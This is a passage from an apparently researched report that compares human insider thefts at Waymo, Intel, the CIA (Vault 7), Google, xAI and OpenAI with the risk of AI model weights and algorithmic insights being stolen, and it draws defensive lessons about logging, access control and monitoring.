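These properties make it hard to protect customer data by limiting how much of it people can move. When the commissioner's investigators examined Desjardins' new controls, they found that staff could still make small file transfers without approval. Desjardins changed the process so that approval depends on how sensitive the information is, regardless of file size. That is the better test for customer lists, because a small file can hold thousands of people's details. Size limits are more promising for model weights, which are far larger and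 probably of little use if only part of them is stolen.

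## Source code and designs taken to a competitor

Engineering designs resemble model weights more closely than customer records do. They result from years of expensive research and are useful mainly to another company in the same business, which the owner can often sue. Complaints, pleas and judgments in cases involving Google's self-driving car project and the chipmaker Intel show how employees took such files and what the owners could do afterwards.

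### The Waymo download

Anthony Levandowski joined Google in 2007, helped found its self-driving car project and later led its work on lidar, a sensor that measures distance by bouncing laser beams off objects. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016, and lawyers use that name for the earlier years too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019), Levandowski had decided by September 2015 to leave and start his own company, and that autumn he began talking to Uber about investing in it or buying it.

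In *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2017), an early ruling in Waymo's suit against Uber, Judge Alsup traced the copying. On 3 December 2015 Levandowski searched the company's intranet for how to log in to the server that held the project's design files. On 11 December he installed the software the server required and downloaded more than 14,000 files, about 9.7 gigabytes, to his work laptop. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours. On 18 December he installed a new operating system, which wiped the laptop. In January 2016 he copied six more documents from Google Drive to a personal device, and on 27 January he resigned without notice.

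The copying itself probably took less than eight hours, since 9.7 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes to copy at ten megabytes a second, a modest speed for a portable drive.

Google protected the server much better than Desjardins protected its shared drive. It encrypted the traffic and regularly audited who had access, and employees had to ask an administrator for a username and password. These measures keep out strangers, but Levandowski ran the lidar team and had permission to read the files. He could also download complete copies, presumably because engineers needed the drawings on their own computers.

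Google's network recorded what Levandowski did. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Requests That Federal Judge Block Uber From Operating Its Self-Driving Tech* quotes Gary Brown, a Google forensics engineer, explaining that the logs can identify the device and the action, such as a download from a secure repository. But Waymo grew suspicious only in the summer of 2016, when several employees left to join him, and Brown found the download around October, ten months after it happened. By then Uber had bought Levandowski's company, Otto, for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving cars.

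Waymo had no sign that Uber was using the files until 13 December, when someone at a firm that made circuit boards for Waymo copied a Waymo employee into an email by mistake. The attached drawings showed a lidar board for Uber that, according to Waymo, closely resembled its own. Waymo sued in February 2017.

Uber had known more than Waymo did. Before the purchase, it hired the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg to examine Levandowski and some of his colleagues. The investigators copied the contents of 28 devices and 25 cloud accounts, according to the *Stroz Report*. Levandowski told them about folders of Google data on his laptop and in his Dropbox account, as SiliconANGLE (2017) reported when the report became public. Alsup had already concluded that Uber knew, or should have known, that Levandowski had kept Waymo's files.

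### Settlement, plea and pardon

Levandowski was not a defendant in the civil suit, and Uber had fired him by June 2017, according to Reuters (2017). Uber denied using Waymo's secrets or telling him to take anything. The two companies settled in February 2018, four days into the trial, so no jury decided whether Waymo's trade secrets had reached Uber. Uber gave Waymo 0.34 per cent of its shares, worth about $244.8 million, and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software, as Fortune (2018) reported. In *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement* (2018), Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi, expressed regret but said he still did not believe that any trade secrets had reached the company.

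Alsup had sent the evidence to federal prosecutors in May 2017, taking no position on whether they should bring charges (*Order of Referral to United States Attorney*, 2017). In August 2019 a grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets, 26 over files from the design server and seven over documents from Google Drive.

He pleaded guilty to one count, which covered a single document from Google Drive, an internal tracker of the project's weekly progress, but none of the 14,000 design files. In his plea agreement, he also admitted downloading thousands of project files to his personal laptop, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The agreement put the loss from his theft at up to $1.5 million, less than one per cent of what Uber had paid to settle.

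Alsup also heard the criminal case and called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". In August 2020 he sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution to Waymo, but let him stay free until the danger from COVID-19 had passed. He had not yet gone to prison when President Trump fully pardoned him, which the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) announced on 20 January 2021. That week, Tech Brew's *Self-driving Engineer Anthony Levandowski Receives Presidential Pardon* (2021) noted that Levandowski owed Google's parent company $179 million from a separate private arbitration.

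### Two cases at Intel

Varun Gupta worked at Intel for nearly ten years as a product marketing engineer and left for Microsoft in January 2020. Before leaving, he used his work computer to copy about 4,000 files to his own portable drives, and he opened some of them in his new job between February and July 2020, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Tech Engineer Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secrets from Semiconductor Giant*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Settles With Engineer Who Took Secret Docs to Microsoft* reports that he took documents about Intel's Xeon server processors, including prices and strategy.

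Storyboard18's *Ex-Intel engineer fined $34,472 for stealing confidential documents before joining Microsoft* (2025) reported that Intel's staff became suspicious when Gupta knew more than he should have during negotiations with Microsoft. Microsoft cooperated with the investigation. Intel sued Gupta in February 2021 and settled later that year for an undisclosed sum, with a penalty of at least $100,000 if he broke the terms, according to Windows Central's *Former Intel engineer admits he stole secrets on way to Microsoft* (2021).

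The criminal case took longer, and Gupta pleaded guilty to possessing stolen trade secrets in 2025. That August, a judge sentenced him to two years' probation and a $34,472 fine. Gupta received no prison time for taking thousands of files, whereas Judge Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months for one document. The judges were weighing different conduct, and Alsup had also seen evidence about the other 14,000 files in Levandowski's case.

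Intel's case against Jinfeng Luo is unresolved, and the account of the copying here is Intel's allegation. Luo had been a software engineer there since 2014. Intel told him on 7 July 2025 that his job would end on 31 July, and it sued him on 31 October, according to Security Boulevard's *Intel Sues Ex-Employee It Claims Stole 18,000 Company Files* (2025). Intel says that about a week before his last day, Luo plugged an external drive into his work laptop and tried to copy sensitive data, but its DLP software blocked him. Intel also alleges that between 28 and 31 July he connected a personal network storage device to the laptop and copied about 18,000 files, some marked "Intel Top Secret", according to Canby First's *Ex-Intel Engineer Accused of Stealing Thousands of Confidential Files*.

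A network storage device is a small box of hard drives that computers reach over a network. Press accounts of the suit don't explain why Intel's software stopped one device and not the other, but rules written for USB drives may not have covered network storage. Hackread's *Intel Sues Ex-Engineer for Stealing 18,000 'Top Secret' Files* reports that Intel detected the second transfer, but not in time to stop it. If Intel's account is right, Luo kept his laptop and his access for several days after its software blocked a theft.

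In March 2026 Luo asked the court to dismiss the suit. He said he had not received proper notice of it and had responded promptly once he found out (Lidgett, 2026, *Former Intel Engineer Fights Trade Secret Suit*).

### Copying before departure

All three men had already found another job or knew they would need one. Each admitted copying, or was accused of copying, files that his employer had trusted him with, and none had to get past a password to do it. Each employer later used its records to reconstruct what had happened.

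According to Intel, Luo copied files in his last four days. Levandowski downloaded the design files 47 days before he resigned. Cyberhaven found that incidents rise in the two weeks before a resignation, but a company that reviewed only those two weeks would have missed Levandowski's main download. Companies have to keep records for longer than that and review them. If Waymo had checked Levandowski's downloads on the day he resigned, it could have found the copying about nine months sooner, before Uber bought Otto.

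The files usually come from systems that the employee uses every day, so theft is hard to distinguish from normal work. In the weeks before they joined Otto, two other Waymo employees exported documents from Google Drive, one of them five and the other three. The first swore that he had needed the documents for his job and had taken no copies with him, but the log of his exports would look the same whether or not that was true.

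Levandowski is partly an exception. He had to look up how to log in to the design server and install software to use it, so he probably didn't work with those files routinely, at least on that laptop. A senior manager who downloads 14,000 files after what may be his first login is behaving very differently from an engineer who opens a few drawings a day. An automatic alert could have flagged that difference without any information about his plans.

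Trade-secret law may make companies too content with logs and passwords. The California statute that Waymo relied on protects information as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Uber did not dispute that Waymo had made such efforts. A company can therefore meet the legal standard with safeguards that failed to stop the theft.

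### What the new employer gains

Stolen designs can mainly save a competitor time. Waymo said in its *Complaint* (2017) that it had spent nearly seven years, tens of millions of dollars and tens of thousands of engineering hours on lidar. It alleged that Otto and Uber had used its secrets to build a comparable system in nine months. Waymo had also explored many designs that proved too complex or too expensive, and a competitor who knew which ones could avoid repeating that work.

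Haoyang Yu, an engineer at the US chipmaker Analog Devices, started his own firm while still working there and used a stolen design to copy one of his employer's microchips. He began selling the copy before Analog Devices had released the original, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In 2022, a jury convicted him over that design and acquitted him of the other charges.

Intel alleged that the documents Gupta took gave Microsoft an unfair advantage in negotiating the price of Xeon processors. The reports don't show that he took any code or circuit drawings. Microsoft was a customer in those talks, not a competitor, and a customer who knows the seller's pricing strategy can use it without having to build a product.

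In each example, a person could use part of what was taken. About two of Levandowski's 9.7 gigabytes came from lidar folders, and one circuit-board layout could have been useful without the rest. Uber searched its servers and reported finding none of the files, but Alsup was not reassured, because Levandowski could consult them at home and bring only the answers to work. Such misuse, he wrote, "might be virtually untraceable", since Uber could attribute any breakthrough to its own research or to Levandowski's talent.

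### What a lawsuit can take back

In May 2017, before the trial, Alsup ordered Uber to take Levandowski off all lidar work and to use its full authority as his employer to get the files back. Uber also had to account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any part of them. Waymo's lawyers and one expert could inspect Uber's lidar designs, source code and emails. A special master, an independent monitor working for the court, could visit Uber to check that it was complying.

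But the judge refused to stop Uber from using the disputed designs. Waymo had listed 121 trade secrets, and he thought some were just textbook optics. He also rejected its patent claims as too weak. Waymo's expert had studied the misdirected drawings and wrongly predicted that Uber's lidar would send and receive light through a single lens. Waymo had better evidence on two features, where Uber's lidar matched its specifications and Uber had no convincing account of how its engineers had arrived at them. By January 2018, Waymo's claims were down to eight trade secrets, according to a pre-trial order of the U.S. District Court (2018).

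Separating stolen ideas from a competitor's own work is slow even when the competitor cooperates. Alsup predicted it would be "a bone-crushing endeavor". Under the settlement, Waymo and Uber jointly hired an independent expert to check Uber's software. In November 2019, almost four years after the download, Uber disclosed that the expert had made an adverse finding about some of the software's functions. Li (2019) reported in *Waymo self-driving tech used by Uber might result in licensing deal* that Uber would have to license technology from Waymo or redesign its own, which Uber warned could delay its self-driving cars.

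Courts can punish the company that receives stolen trade secrets as well as the thief. The chipmaker United Microelectronics Corporation pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and paid a $60 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft*. It also agreed to help prosecute its co-defendant, a company owned by the Chinese state. In Yu's case, the judge sentenced him to six months in prison, fined him $55,000, and barred him from the microchip industry during his three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

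Uber lost money, an executive and time, so Waymo's suit probably reduced what Uber gained. But the suit depended on a misdirected email, and on Uber having valuable shares and having to obey a California court.

### A rival laboratory with stolen weights

An AI company that ran a competitor's stolen model would face the same legal risks. AI companies already accuse each other of profiting from what departing employees take. In a trade secrets suit, Apple alleges that at least 11 more of its former employees kept or used its information when they joined OpenAI (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI alleges that an employee who returned to Apple sent himself more than a hundred files, but Apple says it can't find any of them (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026)).

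Weights should be better evidence of copying than designs are. Two engineers may independently choose the same spacing for the parts on a circuit board, but two companies that train models separately won't arrive at the same billions of numbers. If a court ordered a comparison and the numbers matched, the rival could hardly claim to have developed the model itself. A little further training would change the numbers, but the copy should still be much closer to the original than an independently trained model.

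A stolen model would also be harder to use in secret than a stolen drawing. Levandowski could read a drawing alone at home, but a model would have to run on the rival's servers, and anyone who operates them could become a witness. The bigger danger is that a rival could run the model for a few months to learn how it behaves, train its own model on the stolen model's answers, and then delete the weights. The owner would then have to try to prove that the rival's progress was not the rival's own work, much as Waymo did.

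A competitor, though, may have more use for stolen code and research notes than for weights. A laboratory with a strong model of its own can't add part of another model to it, because the weights work only together and in the architecture they were trained for. It can add a method for preparing training data, code that makes training cheaper or a list of failed experiments to its own work, and use them again for its next model. An engineer who leaves one AI company for another is therefore more likely to take code and notes than weights. Engineers also remember much of this information. Alsup held that general engineering principles are "part of the intellectual equipment of technical employees" and belong to no company, so a new employer can lawfully gain a good deal just by hiring someone.

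The Waymo case also suggests that keeping weights on a server won't protect them if employees can download them. Waymo kept its designs on a server with encryption, passwords and an audited list of users, but Levandowski still left with 9.7 gigabytes of them because anyone on the list could download a complete copy. An AI company can more easily block such downloads, since few of its researchers need the file itself. Size helps too, because a terabyte of weights would be about a hundred times what Levandowski took.

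Lawsuits deter companies with something to lose in court, but a foreign intelligence service has no such exposure. Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, sold secret national security software for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and prosecutors said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced to 87 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A US court can imprison the seller, but it can't send a special master to inspect a foreign government's computers. Once someone has published model weights, a court order against one holder also doesn't stop others from using their copies.

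## The CIA hacking tools taken by an administrator

In 2016 a programmer at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) copied an archive of the agency's tools for breaking into phones, computers and internet-connected televisions. WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing material from the archive on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7. Of the well-documented insider thefts, this one is probably the most similar to a theft of model weights, because a technically skilled insider took an extremely valuable central archive that few people could reach.

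### An administrator who lost his rights

Joshua Schulte worked from 2012 to 2016 in the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the part of the CIA that gathers intelligence by hacking. He was a developer and, for a time, also administered one of the servers and the programs that developers used to build their tools, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. Administrators set up a system and decide what other people can do on it, so they usually have far more access than ordinary users.

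The tools were on DevLAN, a classified network with no connection to the internet. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2022), prosecutors told the jury that about 200 people in the CIA could use it. All of them had a security clearance and a need for the information, and they could reach the network only from the center's offices. Schulte added that people had to pass armed guards and use a badge to get in and out.

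In March 2016, after a dispute between Schulte and another developer, managers moved him to a different branch and took away his control of some projects. He asked to keep control of one of them and, according to prosecutors, was refused four times. On 14 April he used his administrator rights to give himself control anyway. A colleague quickly noticed. That weekend, staff changed the passwords and login keys and transferred the administrators' role to another division. On 18 April the CIA warned him in writing not to restore his own rights.

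The CIA caught an administrator abusing his position and acted within two days, while Waymo took ten months to find Levandowski's download. But the CIA left open an administrator session that Schulte had already started on one server. On 20 April, staff learned by email that one of the programs would soon move to another server, which would have ended his remaining access. That evening, according to the Justice Department, he used the session to regain his old rights, copied backups of the center's entire tool archive and deleted hundreds of log files.

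The CIA had warnings before the theft. In a recorded interview with security staff on 8 April, Schulte said that he would still have full access to everything even if managers removed his permissions. Prosecutors said that nobody had used an administrator account on that server for almost six months before he logged in on 15 April. An automatic alert for such a rare login could have led someone to the open session five days before the theft.

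### What the CIA's task force found

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. Prosecutors used part of the report as evidence at Schulte's first trial. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained that redacted excerpt and released it in 2020, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

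The task force wrote that everyday security at the center had become "woefully lax". People shared administrator passwords, and the network had no effective controls on removable media. Old data stayed available to users indefinitely. Most of the sensitive hacking tools were not in separate compartments, so a person who needed one tool could often reach others.

DevLAN also had no user activity monitoring, which records what each person does on a system, and its server logs were too weak for a proper audit. The task force thought that better monitoring and logs could have deterred or detected the theft, and possibly prevented it. Without them, it could not work out how much Schulte had taken. Its estimate ran from 180 gigabytes, which would have fitted on a single portable drive, to 34 terabytes, which would have filled several of the largest hard drives then on sale.

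An organisation that doesn't know what it lost has to assume it lost everything. Prosecutors said the CIA switched off the whole network, shelved and rewrote tools overnight, and had to rebuild much of its hacking capability from scratch. The Justice Department put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. At the sentencing, however, Judge Furman said, "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage" (Fortune, 2024).

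DevLAN had nevertheless complied with every CIA requirement in force at the time. The agency had secured its main office network early, but it let individual units run their own systems so they could work faster, and it let them decide how strictly to police themselves. The task force called these systems "shadow IT". An AI company could make a similar mistake if it monitored laptops and email closely but left the security of its research servers, which hold the weights, to the engineers who use them.

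### What the trial proved and left open

In March 2020, the first jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but could not agree on the eight most serious charges, according to Courthouse News' *Espionage retrial of accused ‘Vault 7’ leaker moves to jury deliberations*. Schulte represented himself at the retrial, and in July 2022 a second jury convicted him of four counts of espionage, four of computer hacking and one of obstruction. Two of the espionage counts concerned secrets that he sent, or tried to send, from jail.

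Furman later threw out the obstruction count but let the others stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). Weld (2023), in *Ex-CIA Coder's Conviction Mostly Upheld In WikiLeaks Case*, quotes Furman calling the evidence on espionage and hacking "more than sufficient". In February 2024 Furman sentenced Schulte to 40 years, mostly for the leak but also for child sexual abuse images found on his computer. According to *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*, an analysis by the press-freedom group RCFP, nobody had received a longer sentence for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying for a state.

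No log recorded the copying, so prosecutors relied on other evidence. Someone had opened the backup files during the roughly 75 minutes when Schulte had regained access. The material on WikiLeaks matched those backups, including errors introduced when the CIA's software made the backups. Schulte had also deleted logs that evening, and in the following two weeks he wiped his computer and several drives at home. He told the jury that the missing record was a reason to doubt his guilt. The prosecution compared him to a burglar who erases the security footage from inside a bank vault.

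The trial also didn't establish how the files left the building. Prosecutors made no claim about that, according to *The Josh Schulte Trial Moves to Deliberations* (2022), a post on the blog emptywheel. The Justice Department says Schulte sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer, which doesn't explain how they got onto that computer. Schulte argued that the backups must have left on some device, that his workstation's logs showed none connected at the time, and that prosecutors had no theory of which one it was. The jury convicted him anyway, but its verdict doesn't show that he used a USB drive. The lack of effective controls on removable media was a serious weakness whether or not he exploited it.

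Schulte also said that nobody could have copied the backups, which he put at 200 gigabytes or more, in an hour and a quarter. Copying 200 gigabytes in that time requires about 44 megabytes per second. A typical wired office network can carry up to about 125, so the copying was feasible if DevLAN was that kind of network. A prosecution expert testified that the copying was possible, but according to Schulte, prosecutors never told the jury how fast the network was.

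The same calculation helps narrow the task force's estimate. Copying 34 terabytes in 75 minutes would have required a speed of about 7,600 megabytes a second, far more than ordinary office equipment can manage. Unless Schulte also copied files on other days, the loss was probably much closer to 180 gigabytes.

### Why the usual rules missed an administrator

The CIA relied heavily on secrecy and on the people it had cleared. But a clearance is a judgement about someone at the time of the check, and Schulte's quarrel with his managers came years after he joined. Prosecutors attributed the theft to ego and anger, while Schulte said he had no motive. Nothing in the trial suggested that anyone had recruited or paid him, so a company that watches mainly for foreign recruiters could miss someone like him. The task force found that the CIA had failed to act on warning signs in a coordinated way,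 partly because its medical, personnel and security offices did not always share what they knew.

The CIA had special reviews and training for "privileged users", its term for people with elevated rights, but these covered only its main office network. They left out administrators of systems like DevLAN and developers with unusual access, and Schulte belonged to both groups.

Most security rules depend on the people they restrict being unable to change them, but administrators often can. They can also delete logs stored on the systems they run, which is a strong reason to keep copies elsewhere. Levandowski wiped his laptop, but he couldn't alter Google's network logs, which still showed what he had downloaded.

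The backups made the problem worse because they contained the data from every project, whereas the CIA had argued with Schulte over permission to control individual ones. They were secondary copies, like the files on Desjardins' shared drive, although the CIA had put them in a restricted folder. An AI company may likewise keep a short list of researchers who can read the weights but forget the engineers who manage the storage and backups. Nevo's calculation about 50 people with full access should include those engineers, and limits on who may copy the weights should apply to them too.

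Prosecutors counted about 200 people with access to DevLAN, while Schulte counted at least 400 because he included a second group of staff whose network was connected to it. He told the jury that hundreds of people could have stolen the data, according to Court TV's *Acting as own lawyer, accused CIA coder argues for acquittal* (2022). Network access did not give all of them access to the backups, but shared passwords and weak logs made it harder to rule anyone out.

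The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, 321 days after Schulte copied the files. Prosecutors believed WikiLeaks needed much of that time to repair the damaged backups. The task force wrote that if a hostile state had received the data and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

### How the archive differed from model weights

Many people could use parts of the CIA's archive because it contained separate tools and guides to operating them. By October 2017, WikiLeaks had published detailed descriptions of 35 tools. According to SecurityWeek, the leak made the tools available to foreign intelligence services, hackers and extortionists. A small criminal group could study one tool on an ordinary computer, but would have little use for part of a large model's weights.

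Publication also affects hacking tools and model weights differently. The CIA's tools depended on secrecy, because a target that recognises a tool can block it or identify who is behind it. The U.S. Department of Justice (2022) said Schulte knew that publication would make the tools "essentially useless". A model whose weights leak works just as well for its developer as before, but the developer no longer controls who uses it.

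DevLAN was an office network, with developers working beside one another at computers connected to it. One of its main programs ran on a server that belonged to a single branch. Prosecutors called this a historical accident, saying that the server had enough space when the CIA installed the program. The developers who used the program had also been its administrators. In a data centre, a company can more easily put separate staff in charge of the hardware and keep the weights away from the computers on people's desks. But the company has to enforce that separation, since the CIA's backups were taken even though they were not stored on an ordinary workstation.

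The part of the archive most like model weights was the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of all the tools and took up several terabytes, about the size RAND expected for leading models. The task force concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, although WikiLeaks claimed to have published only a small part of what it held. The task force reasoned that the folder was better protected, that its size made it harder to export, and that WikiLeaks was publishing older versions of tools when Gold contained newer ones that were easier to use. The last reason is only indirect evidence, because WikiLeaks could have been holding the newer versions back. If the folder did stay inside the CIA, its size may have helped keep it there, but nobody can separate that effect from the effect of its better protection.

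## Insider cases at AI companies

The CIA archive resembled model weights in its value and in how few people could access it. The material that insiders have taken from AI companies, or are accused of taking, looks more like the designs stolen from Waymo and Intel. The best-documented case is at Google, where an engineer copied documents about the data centres where the company trains its models. xAI and OpenAI have accused departing employees of taking files, and US prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder.

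### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helps graphics chips run AI models efficiently. His job gave him permission to read confidential material about Google's data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account at intervals between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

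The files described Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They also covered systems built from graphics chips and a custom network card. The files would help a company build machines for training a model like Gemini, Google's main AI model, and Ding was trying to start such a company. Nobody could use them to run Gemini itself.

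Less than a month after his first upload, he began receiving emails from the head of a young Beijing technology company about a job as chief technology officer that paid about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. That November, he sent a company chat group a document that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's platform.

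Google had more safeguards than most of the companies in the older cases. It logged file transfers to cloud services, and automated tools and analysts searched network and badge records for signs of malicious activity. A DLP system monitored certain transfers. The security team received an alert if someone's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another. But according to the indictment, Ding prepared the files in a way that helped him evade immediate detection. The uploads went on for almost a year.

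Google noticed nothing until Ding uploaded more files, to a second personal account, on 2 December 2023 while he was in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and didn't intend to leave the company. He also signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and deleted all non-public material from his job, but he didn't mention the files in the first account. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

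On 29 December Google learned that Ding, as chief executive of Zhisuan, had presented the company to investors in Beijing. Google cut off his network access, searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads, 587 days after they began. Waymo had taken about half as long to find Levandowski's download. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China.

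If Google's investigators had searched the company's own records on 8 December instead of relying on Ding's statement, they would have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner. The delay mattered because Ding had signed the statement before he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. He downloaded them from his cloud account less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

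### What the court decided about Ding

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets and argued that these let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

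Ding's lawyers said that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. They also said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, so Google had not made the reasonable efforts at secrecy that the law requires. The jury wasn't persuaded. According to the indictment, Google limited access to the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. Both could be true if prosecutors did not count most of the widely available documents as trade secrets. Still, 160,000 people is 3,200 times the 50 who have access to the weights in Nevo's example.

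In August Judge Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and let the theft counts stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Ding had praised Chinese industrial policy to investors as a reason to back him, and had applied to a Shanghai government programme that recruits people with research experience abroad. But the judge saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it any trade secrets. He ruled that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

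On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Levandowski had received 18 months. MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

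The US government has also acted against companies outside the court's reach. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Sanctions can make it harder for a foreign company to do business, but they don't recover documents or reveal who has read them.

### Files taken by departing employees

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, he admitted taking files when the company questioned him. If the account is right, the theft began like Levandowski's, with valuable files already on a laptop. Weights stored only on servers would not have been there to copy.

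In a court filing on 14 October 2026, OpenAI alleged that a former employee had sent more than 100 files to personal accounts before returning to Apple, including images of an unreleased device and manufacturing data. The employee, whom OpenAI has not named, had come from Apple and stayed at OpenAI for six months. He sent some of the files just after midnight on 2 June, his last day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*. OpenAI also said that he had presented its product plans to senior managers at Apple. Stanciuc doesn't explain how OpenAI discovered any of this.

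Apple denies OpenAI's allegation, saying that its rules bar new staff from using a former employer's confidential data and that it found no OpenAI files on its servers. That search could not settle the matter, because OpenAI claims the files went to the employee's personal accounts. Judge Alsup had the same doubt about Uber's search for Waymo's files.

No court has ruled on OpenAI's allegation, and OpenAI had not yet made it a formal claim against Apple because it wanted time to investigate first. OpenAI made the allegation in a filing in a case Apple brought in July, which accuses former Apple employees of taking hardware secrets to OpenAI. OpenAI disputes this, but it agreed not to use the alleged secrets during the case after the judge said he was "highly likely" to order it. Investigators will copy the devices of 14 employees who may have Apple's data. Reuters expected a trial in October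 2027, so a court may not determine who took the files until more than a year after they were moved.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room used by its executives. It allegedly found a second one in an unattended bag on 5 October. Four days later, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he was charged with secretly installing a recording device.

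The offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, carries up to five years in prison. No plea from Alfozan had been reported as of mid-October, according to Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, and he is presumed innocent. Prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the room, which hosted meetings on confidential technical and commercial matters. They had asked the court to keep the case secret until his arrest because he might flee. He, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

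OpenAI says that it lost no model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations, which a recorder captures. The device's contents were encrypted when OpenAI found it, and the authorities have not said whether anyone has read them. OpenAI used its own AI models to study the device and identify who had planted it.

The FBI is investigating with help from the Justice Department's counterintelligence section, and the US attorney has called the case a matter of national security. But as of mid-October, prosecutors had neither alleged that a foreign government directed Alfozan nor offered a motive. The Ding case is a reason for caution, because prosecutors there had investor presentations and an application to a Chinese government programme, and still could not prove to the judge's satisfaction that Ding intended to help that government.

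A hidden recorder avoids nearly every safeguard against copying files. The person who plants it doesn't need permission to read documents or a working USB port, so DLP and device control have nothing to inspect. It also needs very little storage. At 32 kilobits a second, which is enough for clear speech, an hour of conversation takes up about 14 megabytes, so a 32-gigabyte memory card could hold more than 2,000 hours. The most relevant safeguards are locking rooms and searching them for hidden devices, including behind televisions.

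### Why know-how is easier to take than weights

The recorder could capture people discussing the reasoning behind a model, but it would be useless for stealing the weights, which consist of billions of numbers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier study of weights to this kind of knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better way of cleaning training data or a method that makes a finished model cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and knowledge that is already public.

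An insight is harder to protect if it is simple, if many employees need it, if it exists in many places, or if outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Weights are easier to protect in most of these respects, while insights are in code on developers' hard drives, in design documents and chat messages, and in the memories of employees who can leave. Some of the most valuable insights are also the most compact. The study's example is the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design used in most current language models. Experts at the researchers' workshop thought an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call.

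Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for an attacker to obtain insights. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights, including surveillance inside the building, looking over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of people in conversation. The 20 specialists who rated the methods considered some of them, including exploiting former employees, feasible even for the weakest attackers in the study, such as one person with $1,000 and a few days. The ratings are judgments of what is possible and don't measure how often anyone uses these methods.

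This kind of knowledge may also be worth more than a stolen model to a rival with the chips, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, according to the study, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Two years of such improvements would amount to three halvings, so a company that suddenly received them would need only about an eighth of the computing power. That is an upper estimate for theft, because the rate covers the whole field and many of the improvements behind it were published.

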